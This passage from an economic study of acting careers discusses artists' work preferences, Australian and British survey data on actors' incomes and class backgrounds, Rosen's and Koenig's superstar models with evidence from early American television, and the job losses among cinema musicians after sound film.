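They call film "doubly popular" because it is expensive to make and cheap to copy, and they place theatre between film and painting. The prediction fits what most people would say about the three, but they don't test it by comparing the content of cheap and expensive films. They do cite a survey of more than 1,000 American painters, in which 70% said they had more than once turned down well-paid commissions they found unfulfilling. The same argument implies that artists' tastes should count for more as production gets cheaper.

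A hired actor has even less influence than the film-maker in this model. An actor with a one-day part who worked for nothing would save the producer $1,283, about 0.01% of a $10 million budget. A star's fee can be a large part of the budget, and Cowen and Tabarrok note that film stars sometimes take less money to work on projects they choose. Most actors can't bargain over the script this way, so they can only choose between jobs or make something themselves.

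### How Australian artists divide their time

Throsby and his colleagues have surveyed Australian artists since 1983. The latest edition, Creative Australia's *Artists as workers* (2024), covers eight occupations, with actors and directors counted as one, but leaves out film-makers. It includes people who earn nothing from their art. The 637 artists surveyed earned an average of A$54,500 in 2021–22 (Nicholson, *Creative work still doesn't pay the bills*, 2024). Creative work brought in A$23,200 of that, or 43%. Related work, mostly teaching, brought in A$15,300, and work outside the arts A$16,000.

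As in Britain, the average doesn't show how many artists earned little. Just under half made less than A$10,000 from creative work. The figures also cover writers, painters and musicians, so they don't show what a typical actor earned. The survey counts acting in adverts as artistic work, so creative income includes more than income from an actor's own work. The share of income that came from work the artists would have chosen must therefore be below 43%.

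In the previous edition, *Making Art Work*, Throsby and Petetskaya (2017) found that artists averaged 28 hours a week on creative work, nine on related work and eight outside the arts. Dividing artists' 2014–15 income from each kind of work by those hours gives about A$13 an hour for creative work, A$30 for related work and A$38 for work outside the arts. Throsby's assumption that the day job pays better therefore holds for artists as a whole, who earned nearly three times as much per hour outside the arts as from creative work.

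In the latest survey, 9% of artists worked full-time on their creative practice alone, down from 23% in the previous one, according to Creative Australia's *Major report shows economic conditions for artists at odds with the value* (2024). The pandemic probably explains some of the fall, as a third of the artists said they hadn't got back to their earlier hours.

Economists have disagreed about whether artists are unusually poor. In 1986 Randall Filer used American census data to show that artists' total income hardly differed from that of equally educated workers. Rengers recounts that in later studies, too, artists' total earnings looked more reasonable than people had assumed, but their earnings from art were low. A census tends to record people by their main source of income, so an actor who mostly waits tables may be counted as a waiter, which leaves the more successful actors to represent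 the profession. The Australian survey avoids this problem by finding artists through arts organisations' membership lists, and in that survey their total income was 26% below the workforce average.

### Which acting jobs actors want

The 2017 edition also asked artists which kinds of work they had ever done, which took most of their time now, and which they would most like to do for artistic satisfaction. These are the answers from actors and directors:

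| Kind of work | Have ever done it | Takes most of their time now | Would most like to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage acting | 70% | 28% | 20% |
| Film acting | 49% | 6% | 22% |
| Television drama or comedy | 47% | 11% | 4% |
| Television adverts | 38% | 3% | 1% |
| Theatre directing | 34% | 15% | 13% |
| Voice-overs | 31% | 3% | 0% |

Over a third of the actors had acted in adverts, but almost none wanted to do mainly advertising work. The 3% share who spent most of their time on adverts understates what the work is worth to actors, since they can keep receiving use fees long after the filming day.

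Still, some actors are proud of their adverts. When Throsby and Petetskaya asked actors about their achievements between 2010 and 2015, 49% listed a television commercial, and 11% chose it as their major achievement. Only 7% chose a lead role with a major theatre company. Some of the 11% may have had little else to choose from, but an advert can also be good work.

Film is harder to reconcile with Cowen and Tabarrok's model. They expect it to leave the least room for personal taste, yet the largest share of actors wanted film work. One explanation is that actors can find a film part satisfying without having any say over the ending. Cowen and Tabarrok also count fame and critical praise among the rewards of art, and film offers plenty of both. Their model seems to describe performers less well than the people who decide what to make.

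### Performers have to wait for work

Rengers and Madden tested the work-preference model on data from an early-1990s Australian survey of 555 "creators", such as writers and painters, and 298 performers. About a third of the performers were actors, and most of the rest were musicians and singers. The researchers estimated how artists' hours changed with pay, separately for those who worked only in their art and those who also had other jobs.

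Among people with jobs outside the arts, doubling the pay from those jobs went with 3.1 more hours of art a week for performers and 2.6 for creators. Throsby's model predicts an increase, while Cowen and Tabarrok's equations allow either result, because a raise gives their artist more money but also means giving up more wages for each hour of art. The increase is small compared with the worked example, where doubling the day job's pay from £13 to £26 would add about 22 hours of acting a week. Performers with doubled outside pay also did 7.8 fewer hours of other work, so more than half of the time they saved didn't go to their art. Some of it presumably went to rest, which Throsby's model leaves out.

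Performers whose art paid twice as much spent 6.4 fewer hours a week on it, whereas Throsby's model and Cowen and Tabarrok's both predict more hours. Rengers and Madden think the data include both artists with regular jobs at decent pay and normal hours and artists who work very long hours for very little. Their measure of pay may also have contributed. They estimated hourly pay from yearly earnings and hours, so an actor who put in many unpaid hours would appear to have low pay and long hours, even if the fee for each paid hour was the same as anybody else's.

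Creators earned about A$8 an hour from their art and A$16 outside it, while performers earned A$11 and A$12.50. By Throsby's formula, performers should have spent almost all their working time on their art, because it paid only about A$1.50 an hour less than other work. Yet they spent 11 hours a week in jobs outside the arts, compared with eight for creators, and were more likely to have been unemployed. Rengers and Madden's explanation is that performers run short of artistic work before they run short of money to support it. Unlike a painter, who can paint in any free afternoon, an actor needs someone to offer a part.

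The later survey supports this. Two-thirds of Australian artists wanted more time for their creative work. They mostly blamed money for not having it, but performing artists were especially likely to blame a lack of available work.

So a better-paid day job can't get an actor 600 more hours of parts, but it can free up time for auditions, classes, writing, or putting on a show. Almost half of actors and directors had done some serious writing by the 2017 survey, up from 28% in the 2009 survey. Throsby and Petetskaya report that performing artists account for most of the increase in people working across art forms. That could reflect actors making their own parts when nobody offers them any, though cheaper equipment and online publishing probably helped too.

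### Using one job to pay for another

Hans Abbing, a Dutch visual artist who writes about the economics of art, describes his own case in *Support for artists*. He used to paint portraits on commission, which he regarded as inferior work. Portraits were to him roughly what adverts are to many actors. When the Dutch government gave him a large grant for "innovative artists", he stopped taking commissions and spent the time on his own art. His income didn't rise, and he believes that a newcomer took his place in the portrait market.

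The arrangement is less comfortable when the paying job takes up the week. Tristen Harwood, a writer whom Throsby and Petetskaya's team interviewed, had a full-time, one-year post at the University of Melbourne. It gave him some financial freedom but left him only weekends for freelance criticism and little time for his fiction. It also kept him from taking a residency he thought important at that stage of his career.

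An actor in Harwood's position would have more trouble, because a part can come up at a few days' notice and film on a Tuesday. In Throsby's model every hour is interchangeable, so the job with the higher wage is always better. But an actor might do better earning £13 an hour in a bar where they can swap shifts than £16 in an office where they can't. Commercial performing suits actors partly because the jobs are short and the fees are high. The Australia Council (2021) gives actors who run corporate training as an example of artists using their skills in other industries.

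Occasionally an artist earns a salary for the work they want to do. Nathan Stoneham, who studied drama, freelanced for years, making theatre and music with community groups and applying for one small grant after another. At 30 he got a full-time post at a new theatre and community centre, doing much the same work, and was financially secure for the first time. Throsby and Petetskaya describe such posts as rare.

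The work-preference model poorly predicts what the most successful artists do. It predicts that artists who can live well on their art will do nothing else, whatever other work they are offered. But Rengers points out that many stars also work in advertising, television and business. They may want the money to pay for a film that no studio would fund, but they may also want it for its own sake, a motive the model leaves out.

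Actors' other jobs also affect what producers have to pay. Smith noticed that people who already have one living will do a second job for less than it would otherwise pay. An actor who pays the rent by working in a call centre can accept a part that wouldn't cover it, and so can the other actors who want the part. A cast's other jobs therefore partly fund a fringe play. Writing for The Conversation, Throsby and Petetskaya describe artists' willingness to work for less than they could earn elsewhere as a subsidy to the arts.

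### Whether actors are just gambling

All of this assumes that actors accept low pay because they like acting. They might instead be taking an ordinary gamble on becoming stars, or they might overestimate their chances.

The British figures give the gambling explanation some support, because a few high earners raise the mean income from performing above what a typical British worker earns. Someone who didn't mind risk could take up acting purely for the money, because a small chance of a very large income could make up for a large chance of a small one. However, the mean overstates what such a person can expect to earn, because it leaves out people who tried acting and gave up, and most of those who never got a recorded part.

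The Glasgow survey gives weak evidence that acting is more than a gamble on stardom. More than half of the respondents who mainly performed were 55 or over, and most of them must have had a fair idea by then of whether they would be stars. If acting were only a gamble, those who had lost should have left. The evidence is weak because a survey of working performers can't count those who did leave.

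How actors spend extra day-job income doesn't distinguish the two motives either, because a person who loved acting and a gambler who wanted more chances to win would both spend it on more acting. The kinds of work actors want are better evidence. A wish to be in films fits both explanations, because films offer the largest prizes. But 20% of the Australian actors and directors most wanted to act on stage and 13% to direct theatre, and hardly anyone gets rich from either. Gambling for money doesn't explain those answers, though gambling for admiration might. Smith thought admiration made up part of the reward in any profession where few people excel, and almost all of it in poetry.

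Abbing considers a taste for risk a minor cause of artists' low incomes. He takes misinformation more seriously, and distinguishes between two kinds of poverty. An actor who knows the odds and accepts £17,000 a year for the sake of the work has little money, but gets work they value in exchange. An actor who expected good parts and spends 15 years mostly in training workshops has the same income without that compensation. Abbing thinks some artists' poverty is of the second kind, but admits that it is hard to tell how much. He also thinks artists prefer art to money partly because parents and art schools teach them to.

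On either explanation, extra money may bring in more artists without making them better off. From 1949, Dutch local authorities had to buy work that met fairly modest standards from professional visual artists on low incomes. Abbing reports that while the scheme ran, the number of art students grew much faster than the number in other vocational training. After the government ended the scheme between 1983 and 1987, growth in the number of art students fell below average, and an unusually large number of the artists who had used the scheme left the profession. Other things changed in the Netherlands over those decades, so the scheme may not have caused all of this. If actors respond in the same way, a technology that made it easier to earn a little from performing would bring in more performers, and the typical one might earn no more than before.

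## Who can afford to stay in acting

An actor can accept low pay for work they love only if something else covers their living expenses. Most actors rely on a day job, and some rely on a parent or partner. The people who stay in acting may therefore differ from those who set out to join it.

British performers come disproportionately from comfortable homes. Ehlinger and colleagues asked respondents what job their household's main earner had when they were about 14. Among those whose main occupation was performing, 52.7% named a professional or managerial job, compared with 23.3% of the UK labour force. The comparison is rough because the 23.3% appears to come from the census for England and Wales, which has no question about what adults' parents did.

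Friedman, O'Brien and Laurison (2016) found in *'Like Skydiving without a Parachute'* that 51% of actors in the official Labour Force Survey came from professional or managerial families, compared with 29% of all adults surveyed. The survey included only 61 actors, but the 51% is close to the Glasgow figure.

Whether working-class people are underrepresented among actors depends on how researchers classify parents' jobs. The Glasgow team found that 21.3% of performers came from the least privileged backgrounds, close to the general population's 22.6%. But the team included the children of technical and craft workers in this group, while Friedman and colleagues put them in the middle group. On the narrower definition, the Glasgow share falls to 10.7%, compared with 33% of adults in the Labour Force Survey.

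Most of the Glasgow respondents started work decades ago, so their backgrounds are weak evidence of who is getting in now. *A Class Act* (Holt-White, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), a report for the education charity the Sutton Trust, cites research on creative workers such as actors, musicians and writers. Of those born between 1953 and 1962, 16.4% had working-class backgrounds, compared with 7.9% of those born four decades later. Part of the fall reflects a shrinking working class. But among creative workers aged 35 and under, people from middle-class families outnumber those from working-class families by about four to one, compared with less than two to one in the workforce as a whole. *Why the working class is being shut out of the arts* (Read, 2026) reports new figures showing a further drop since 2021.

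### Training

Some people rule out the profession before they apply for anything. In a poll that Netflix commissioned, 89% of working-class parents said they would advise their children against a career in film or television because they didn't think it was viable. Their advice is reasonable given what most actors earn.

In the Glasgow survey, 82% of primary-occupation performers had formal training, and more than three-quarters had at least three years of it. Many conservatoires and drama schools charge applicants for an audition, and some also charge for a consultation with a teacher beforehand. Others, including the Royal Central School of Speech and Drama in London, have dropped the audition fee.

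Training also gives actors a way to meet agents. Friedman and colleagues interviewed 47 British actors in 2014 and 2015. Of the 19 from professional or managerial families, 15 had been to one of four leading London drama schools or to Oxford or Cambridge, compared with five of the 18 from working-class families. One interviewee, Lola, trained in Wales because her parents couldn't afford the London schools. Another, Sophie, trained in the north of England, and no London agent came to her graduation showcase, where students perform for agents and casting directors. She signed with a northern agent and found that London agents controlled most of the best work.

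The class divide at drama schools may have narrowed since then. At Central, one of the four London schools, and at the Liverpool Institute for Performing Arts, the proportion of drama students from upper-middle-class backgrounds is below the 25% average for all university students. At the universities of Sheffield, Birmingham and Exeter, it is between 44% and 46%. The drama school figures may include students of stage management and design, so the proportion among acting students could be different.

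### Unpaid and badly paid early work

In a 2018 survey of people in creative occupations, nearly nine in ten had worked for free at some point, and 48% of those under 30 had done an unpaid internship. Actors seldom do internships, but they do perform in small shows for free, hoping to get paid work as a result.

An actor who gives up three 40-hour weeks at a £13-an-hour day job to do an unpaid show loses £1,560 in wages, not counting travel costs. Brian, a black actor from London whom Friedman and colleagues interviewed, said he couldn't take unpaid jobs that sounded like great ideas and might have grown into full productions. He also couldn't afford to try his luck in the United States.

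A 2026 review of the arts in Greater Manchester similarly found that early roles "still pay too little to live on", according to About Manchester's *Radical measures needed to close arts class gap in Greater Manchester*. Fewer than half of the 300 arts workers surveyed, all of whom identified as working class, earned enough to make a living. This figure doesn't show a class difference by itself, because the survey included no middle-class workers and about half of all British performers would probably give the same answer.

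### Living near the work

In the Glasgow survey, 46.7% of people whose primary occupation was performing lived in London, compared with 17.8% of the labour force. The London performers had a median income from performing of £22,500, while those in the north of England, the Midlands and Wales had a median of £12,500. The difference is about £830 a month before tax, and London rents could easily use up much of it.

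Actors who are doing well can afford to stay in London, and those who aren't may have to leave. This raises the London median even if living there doesn't help anyone's career, so the gap doesn't show that an actor who moved from Leeds to London would earn £10,000 more. Friedman and colleagues found that high rents had forced many working-class actors out of the capital. Living became easier for them, but they were further from auditions and agents.

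Working in television from outside London can also be expensive. The television writer Caroline Moran told researchers that she had never had a meeting with a production company outside London, and that the trains were extremely expensive (University of Leeds' *Class still determines who makes a career in TV*). Employers can change this by moving work out of London. *From Evidence To Action* (Johnson and Theodoulides, 2026), a briefing on the British television workforce, describes how the long-running school drama *Waterloo Road*, made outside London, combined paid training with chances to move up to better jobs.

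### Gaps between jobs and help from family

Ray, a working-class actor from the north of England, did almost everything an adviser would recommend. He got a good agent from his graduation showcase, moved to London and worked steadily for nine months. Then he went several months without a part and had to take a full-time job to pay the rent. He thought the exhaustion was hurting his acting career, but he couldn't give up the job.

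Andy, whose parents are clinicians, had the same irregular work, but he could call his mother when money ran short. He explained that a casting director might ring and want him to audition the next day with the lines learnt, so he needed every hour until then to prepare. His family's money paid the bills and gave him that time.

When acting pays less than the day job, a small amount of financial help lets an actor spend much more time acting. In the earlier example of an actor who needs £24,000 a year, £2,000 from a parent would double the hours the actor could afford to spend acting, from 400 to 800.

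Partners can also help actors stay in the profession by sharing the rent, an advantage that actors who live alone don't have. The median household income of the Glasgow performers was £45,000, twice the £22,500 median they earned individually from all their work.

Johnson and Theodoulides use the term "classed risk distribution" to describe how long hours, insecure contracts and informal hiring push financial risk onto individuals, and how people from poorer families are less able to bear it. Their evidence comes from a Film and TV Charity survey in which most respondents work behind the camera. Respondents from working-class and professional families had a similar mix of contracts, but those from working-class families had more often considered leaving the industry.

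Among permanent staff, working-class people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to have considered leaving, so insecure work does not seem to explain the whole difference. They may have smaller savings, have worse prospects of promotion or feel less welcome. Many people who consider leaving may never do so.

### Why the survivors earn about the same

In the Glasgow survey, actors from richer families did not consistently earn more from performing. Median income from performing was £22,500 for the children of small business owners, £17,500 for the children of professionals, and £12,500 for the children of managers and for those of manual and service workers.

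The survey covers only people who are still registered as performers, so it leaves out most of those who couldn't afford to carry on, along with their low earnings. Suppose three groups of 100 people start acting. Everyone in the first group has family support and can keep going on £5,000 a year. People in the other two groups have no support and leave if they earn that little. The survey would then include people earning £5,000 from the first group but not from the other two.

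| Starting group | Earn £5,000 | Earn £17,500 | Earn £40,000 | Still acting | Median of those still acting | Mean of those still acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family support | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 | £17,500 | £18,125 |
| No support, same parts | 40 | 35 | 25 | 60 | £17,500 | £26,875 |
| No support, worse parts | 60 | 25 | 15 | 40 | £17,500 | £25,938 |

A survey of people still acting would find the same median earnings in all three groups. The mean would be even more misleading, because the actors who got the worst parts would appear to earn nearly £8,000 more than those with family support. Only the smaller number of actors left in that group would hint at its disadvantage.

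The Glasgow respondents' backgrounds are that kind of clue, but we can't tell from them how many people of each background started out. Some of the imbalance must come from people who never tried to act. The Manchester review concluded that "many people leave before their careers begin", and a survey of performers with recorded work will hardly ever reach them.

### Whether actors have a class pay gap

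Friedman and colleagues found that actors from professional or managerial families had incomes about £11,000 higher than other actors, after adjusting for education, ethnicity, age, sex, region and whether the actor lived with a partner. Their data came from 402 actors who answered the Great British Class Survey, which ran on the BBC's website from 2011 to 2013.

The survey asked about household income, which includes partners' wages, day jobs and rent from property. One interviewee, Tommy, owned a flat in central London and another that he let out. He had given up acting in his twenties and gone back to it at 30. He would have had a good household income even if he never got a part. Partners' wages can't explain the whole income gap, since it was larger, at about £15,500, among the 203 actors without a partner, but other private income might.

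The respondents were also volunteers, and they were richer and better educated than most actors. Only 40 came from working-class families, and those 40 had an average household income of £37,000, compared with £28,713 for actors from the middle group. So household income doesn't fall steadily from the most to the least privileged backgrounds.

Two of the three researchers later looked at earnings across whole industries in a 2019 book, *The Class Ceiling*. Holt-White and colleagues report that it found a negligible class pay gap in film and television. The gap was £3,000 in the performing arts, too small to distinguish from chance, and more than £15,000 in finance and law.

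These results fit together if class affects what actors have to live on more than what producers pay them. The Glasgow figures also fit this explanation. Performers from professional families had a median income of £27,500 from all their work, compared with £22,500 for those from manual and service families. The difference is only one income band, so it is weak evidence at best.

### Women and disabled performers

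Women made up 39.4% of people in the Glasgow survey whose primary occupation was performing, and 33.9% of those who did no other work. Women and men had the same median income from performing, £17,500, but men earned more from all their work combined (£27,500 against £22,500). The equal medians could again leave out women who quit because they weren't earning enough.

Film and television credits show some of these departures. In the IMDb records that Williams and colleagues studied, women were 37% of people with an acting credit but only 28% of those with long, busy careers. Among people who worked in more than one year, careers of ten years or less were more common for women than for men. Women also tended to have their busiest years earlier and were less likely to return after a long gap.

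The researchers call this gender bias. Credits can't show why someone stopped working, and the records go back to 1888, so they don't describe only today's industry. But a shortage of parts for older women would produce an early peak like this one. Women's low share of first credits also suggests that producers offer them fewer parts from the start.

Even among performers who have stayed in the profession, disabled people earn less. Their median income from performing was £7,500, compared with £17,500 for other performers. Only 56 disabled people answered the question, and the survey didn't adjust for age. Disability is more common among older people, who earn less from performing, so age probably accounts for part of the gap. Other work didn't make up the difference, as disabled performers' median income from all sources was £12,500, compared with £27,500 for others.

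In the Glasgow survey, 4.9% of people whose primary occupation was performing considered themselves disabled, compared with an official figure of 24.4% for the labour force. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey asked people whether they considered themselves disabled, while the official figure counts only health conditions expected to last a year or more. Even so, disabled performers seem to have trouble both entering the profession and earning a living in it.

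### What money would and wouldn't fix

If every new actor received £10,000 a year for the first five years, the grant would cover a good part of the cost of training, London rent and months without work. With that money, Ray could have stayed free for auditions, and Brian could have taken the unpaid jobs that interested him.

It would do much less for Aiden, who has a strong north-eastern accent. British actors told Friedman and colleagues that the profession treats Received Pronunciation, the accent of educated southern England, as neutral. Aiden found that Shakespeare productions kept accents like his for small comic parts. Another actor, Derek, said that casting notices still specified a "genuine RP speaker", although most actors can put the accent on.

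Typecasting is a similar problem. Deborah, a mixed-race actor in her forties from a working-class background, had played a long run of nurses. Nathan, who went to a private school, resented always playing clean-cut middle-class men but admitted that this had brought him a series of leading roles. Mollie, also privately educated, blamed the scripts more than prejudice. In her view, writers create so many middle-class characters that even a fair casting director would hire more middle-class actors.

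Most of the interviewees answered an advertisement or were recruited through other actors, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. But in the Manchester review, 51% of the working-class arts workers also reported bias or bullying over their class, according to Pickard-Whitehead's *Arts dominated by middle class and London, report finds* (2026).

Some barriers involve both money and gatekeepers. A family that pays for a London drama school is also paying for a showcase that the right agents attend. Giving Sophie the fees would have helped her, but so would persuading London agents to travel north, which would have cost her nothing.

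A technology that changes what actors earn will therefore affect those without family support most. If software took over the small commercial jobs that actors do between parts, Andy could still ask his mother for help, while Ray would need more hours in his other job. Technology that makes it cheaper to apply for work has a more limited effect. Self-taping lets an actor in Newcastle audition without buying a train ticket to London, but it doesn't remove any bias the casting director has against the actor's accent.

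## When one performance can reach many more people

Recording and broadcasting probably account for part of the wide pay gap between stars and other actors, because they let a few people perform for millions while everyone else still performs for one live audience at a time.

### Rosen's superstar argument

The American economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why a few people in some professions earn far more than colleagues who are nearly as good. His argument rests partly on audiences' tastes. In most jobs, two average workers can do what one very good worker does, which limits how much more the good one can earn. Entertainment is different because an evening with two mediocre comedians is much less rewarding than one good show, as the economist Felix Koenig told the American Economic Association in *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023).

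The argument also depends on how much it costs to reach more people. Suppose two comedians each fill a 300-seat club. People will pay $1.05 to see the first and $1 to see her rival, so she takes in $315 a night and he takes in $300. Then a television station offers to broadcast one act to 60,000 people. The station has no reason to choose the second-best, and everyone at home can watch the better comedian without taking a seat from anyone else. People still value her act only 5% more than his, but she may now earn many times as much, and some of his audience stays at home to watch her.

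Economists disagree about how much talent explains stars' success. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) notes that Rosen thought superstars were more talented than other artists, though by much less than their incomes suggest. Adler argues that stars need not be more talented at all. People enjoy an artist more when they know the work and can talk about it with others, so a performer who happens to be slightly better known at first can attract a growing share of the audience.

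### Koenig's model

Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the arrival of American television to test Rosen's argument. Koenig (2021), the discussion paper that preceded the journal article, sets out the model and method in detail.

In the model, each theatre hires one actor and earns

Y = π(st)^(1/φ)

Here s is the size of the theatre, t is the actor's talent, π is the price of entertainment, and φ measures how hard it is to make money from a larger audience. If φ is 2, a theatre four times as big earns twice as much with the same actor. If φ falls to 4/3, it earns 2.8 times as much.

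Talent and size are complements, which means each makes the other more valuable. If φ and π were both 1, an actor with a talent of 3 instead of 2 would bring in an extra $100 at a 100-seat theatre and an extra $1,000 at a 1,000-seat one. The biggest theatre can therefore outbid the others for the best actor, the second-biggest gets the second-best, and so on.

Koenig assumes that most theatres are small and a few are very large, and that talent follows a similar pattern. The terms α and β measure how spread out theatre sizes and talent are. The share of entertainers who earn more than a wage ω is then p, where

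ln(p) = γ₀ − γ₁φ

with γ₁ = ln(ω) / (α + β) and γ₀ = [φ / (α + β)] × ln[βπ / (α + β)].

The equation is easier to read when rearranged to give the pay of someone at a given rank:

w = K × p^(−(α + β)/φ), where K = βπ / (α + β)

If 1% of the other performers earn more than a given performer, that performer's p is 0.01. Television lowers φ, so pay rises more steeply towards the top. It also lowers K, because the stars now serve much of the audience and the price of everyone else's work falls.

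Suppose that 1,000 people could work as entertainers, that α + β is 1, and that anyone who would earn less than $8,000 takes another job. Before television, φ is 2 and K is $10,000, and afterwards φ is 4/3 and K is $7,000. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Koenig's equation.

| Annual pay | Entertainers before | Entertainers after |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100,000 | 10 | 29 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 30 | 44 |
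| $30,000 to $50,000 | 71 | 71 |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 333 | 218 |
| $8,000 to $15,000 | 556 | 475 |
| Left for other work | 0 | 163 |

Koenig derives four predictions from the model, and all of them appear in the table:

- More entertainers reach very high pay. The number earning over $100,000 rises from 10 to 29.
- The increase is larger at higher levels of pay. The number earning over $30,000 rises by 29%, the number over $50,000 by 82%, and the number over $100,000 almost triples. Koenig calls this fractal inequality, because the gap also widens among the people at the top.
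- Middle-paid jobs become scarcer, falling here from 333 to 218.
- Some people leave entertainment altogether.

The last two depend on further assumptions. If lower prices led people to buy much more entertainment, the middle might not shrink. And if nobody in the example had a better alternative, the 163 who left would have stayed at low pay.

Koenig focuses on changes in pay because talent has no unit of measurement, so researchers can't directly test whether small differences in talent produce large differences in income. The predictions also distinguish the superstar argument from the more familiar theory that new technology raises demand for skilled workers. That theory doesn't readily explain why jobs would disappear, or why people near the top would gain much less than those at the very top.

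### Television as a natural experiment

American television began with local, live programmes. Stations could relay shows from elsewhere, but the picture was poor, so they mostly filmed near their own antennas with local performers. In *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages*, Koenig (2020) writes that a new station was, for local entertainers, like a giant theatre with room for the whole local population. In the 1949 data, the largest show a labour market could support had an average potential audience of 62,000. Before television, the largest theatres in these markets had between 400 and 12,000 seats.

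Television stations opened in some places before others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed them, ranked places by fixed characteristics such as population. By 1949 stations were filming in about 5% of the 722 local labour markets on the American mainland. The ranking matters because, if stations had opened wherever show business was already booming, a comparison between places would have made the boom look like an effect of television.

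Koenig used census records from 1940, 1950, 1960 and 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that got a station with the change over the same years in places that didn't. If the share of highly paid entertainers rose by five points in one group and by one point in the other, the method would attribute four points to television. The full equation is

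Y = α_m + δ_ot + γX_mt + β_t TV_mt + ε

Y is the outcome for occupation o in labour market m and year t. The first two terms remove permanent differences between places and nationwide changes in each occupation. X covers other influences, including a place's natural advantages for filming, TV is the number of local stations, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the effect of a station, which can change after 1956.

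The main outcome is the share of entertainers whose wages put them in the top 1% of all American workers. Koenig divides by a fixed number of entertainers rather than the number still working in each place, so the share can't rise just because low-paid performers quit.

A pause in licensing provided a further check. In 1948 the FCC discovered that it had miscalculated how far signals travelled and that neighbouring stations were interfering with each other, so it stopped issuing licences for four years. Places that had been next in line had to wait for reasons unrelated to their local entertainment business. If a hidden trend were raising entertainers' pay in the kinds of places the FCC favoured, pay should have risen in these places too.

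Koenig ran another test using the end of local filming. Videotape arrived in 1956 and let producers record a show once and send it around the country, so filming moved to a few centres such as Los Angeles and New York. If local filming had created local stars, there should have been fewer of them after it ended.

### Who gained from television

A local station roughly doubled the share of entertainers with wages in the top 1% of the American distribution, from about 4% to about 8%. Koenig's estimates using different controls and ways of counting showed increases of 92% to 207%, so "doubled" is a cautious summary.

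The gains shrank quickly below the top. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of American wages rose by about half, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number between the 90th and 95th percentiles rose by less. The number fell between the 25th and 90th percentiles and rose in the lowest-paid quarter. This is close to what the model predicts.

There was no such rise in places where the freeze had blocked a station, or among doctors, engineers and managers in places that got one. The local gains also disappeared after videotape arrived. Korla Pandit, an organist who wore a jewelled turban and pretended to be Indian, was one of the stars who lost out. He had his own show on the Los Angeles station KTLA, and viewers voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition. He never achieved it, and by the 1960s he was reportedly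 teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

The disappearance is less clear-cut when Koenig compares whole states instead of local labour markets. States that had more stations in 1950 had no clear advantage in top-earning entertainers in 1960, but they had more of them again in 1970. National production had settled in some of those states by then, which may explain why the advantage returned.

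Television mostly enriched people who were already doing well. Koenig matched 59 television stars listed in a 1949 industry yearbook to their 1940 census records. About 60% of them had been in the top tenth of earners before television arrived, and fewer than 5% had been in the bottom tenth. A trade magazine of the time stated the policy as "Television is going to be made by stars." This evidence doesn't settle the argument between Rosen and Adler, because performers who were well paid in 1940 could have been more talented, better known or both.

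Stars' pay also depended on employers competing for them. Top pay hardly rose in towns with one station, including those where the freeze had kept out a second, but it rose sharply in towns with several. A bigger audience makes a star worth more, but without a rival bidder the station can keep the extra money.

### Who lost work

The job losses reached far more places than the gains did. A station's signal usually travelled beyond the area where it filmed, so many towns could watch television without having a studio that might hire residents. Koenig therefore measured employment in every area that received a signal, and found that it fell by about 13%. There was no such fall in the areas that would have received signals from the blocked stations.

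The 13% fall is less certain than the effect on the stars. The margin of error in the 2021 paper runs from about 1% to about 22%, and when the calculation adjusts for local population, the margin just includes no fall at all. The 13% is also an average across places, so the national loss was smaller if Los Angeles and New York gained jobs making programmes for everyone else. The census would count a singer who took a shop job but still performed on Saturdays as having left the profession.

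Other evidence supports a loss of local work. Spending at county fairs fell by 5% when a television signal arrived, according to Koenig's 2020 article. Live shows that competed directly with television suffered most, while more immersive entertainment was better protected. By that reasoning, an actor in an interactive murder mystery is less likely to lose work to screen performances than one in a conventional touring comedy.

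The two main results, the doubling at the top and the 13% fall in jobs, hardly changed between the drafts and the published article. Some of the others did:

- Local entertainers' top 1% took nearly twice their previous share of income in the first version, Koenig (2019). In the 2021 paper the increase is 57%, or 38% when Koenig compares only places that got stations with places where the freeze blocked them.
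- A station raised pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers by about 17% in the 2020 article and about 20% in the 2021 paper.
- Star entertainers' audiences quadrupled in the 2020 article but grew nearly threefold on a later Koenig conference poster.

### Cinema musicians and sound film

Two decades earlier, another recording technology, film sound, had put cinema musicians out of work without making stars of any of their colleagues. Cinemas had employed musicians to accompany silent films, but from 1926 studios released films with recorded music, and one orchestra's recording could play in every cinema that had the equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) reported that 140 sound machines were in operation in the United States in August 1927. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 cinemas had sound.

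The American Federation of Musicians collected 2% of its employed members' income, so its records show how many worked in theatres. There were 19,780 in the year to mid-1929, 13,860 the next year and 9,795 the year after, a loss of 9,985 jobs, or about half. (The bureau printed 9,885, apparently a subtraction error.) In New York City, the number fell from 3,200 to 1,500 between 1928 and 1931.

Almost all the lost jobs were at cinemas that showed only films, which had employed one to seven musicians each. Large theatres such as the Roxy in New York still needed 50 to 75 players for the concert and the stage acts, and smaller theatres that mixed films with variety also kept their orchestras.

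A cinema with a large orchestra could recover the cost of sound equipment in under four months. According to a history on the website of the New York musicians' union, Local 802 AFM, a 15-piece orchestra cost close to $50,000 a year and the equipment cost $9,000 to $15,000. Small cinemas saved less on wages. One pianist described in the film history *The Birth of the Talkies* had earned about $40 a week, and at that rate the cheapest equipment would have taken more than four years to pay off. Small cinemas presumably installed it mainly because audiences wanted sound. By the union's account, weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930.

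The Depression began in the same years, so the cause is harder to isolate. In Britain, the Minister of Labour told Parliament in July 1931 that 4,478 musicians were registered as unemployed but that she had no information on how far sound films were to blame (Hansard, 1931). In the United States, rising attendance suggests that a shortage of customers wasn't the cause, at least up to 1930.

Projectionists and songwriters gained from the change to sound. A sound projector needed two licensed operators in most unionised cinemas, where a silent one had needed a man and a boy. The big cinema chains said they had hired more projectionists than the roughly 10,000 musicians who had lost their jobs, but the new projectionists were not former musicians. Songwriters did very well, and George and Ira Gershwin accepted $100,000 from the Fox studio to write their first film score. The pianist, meanwhile,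 had been out of work since October 1930 and had taken the civil service examination to become a translator.

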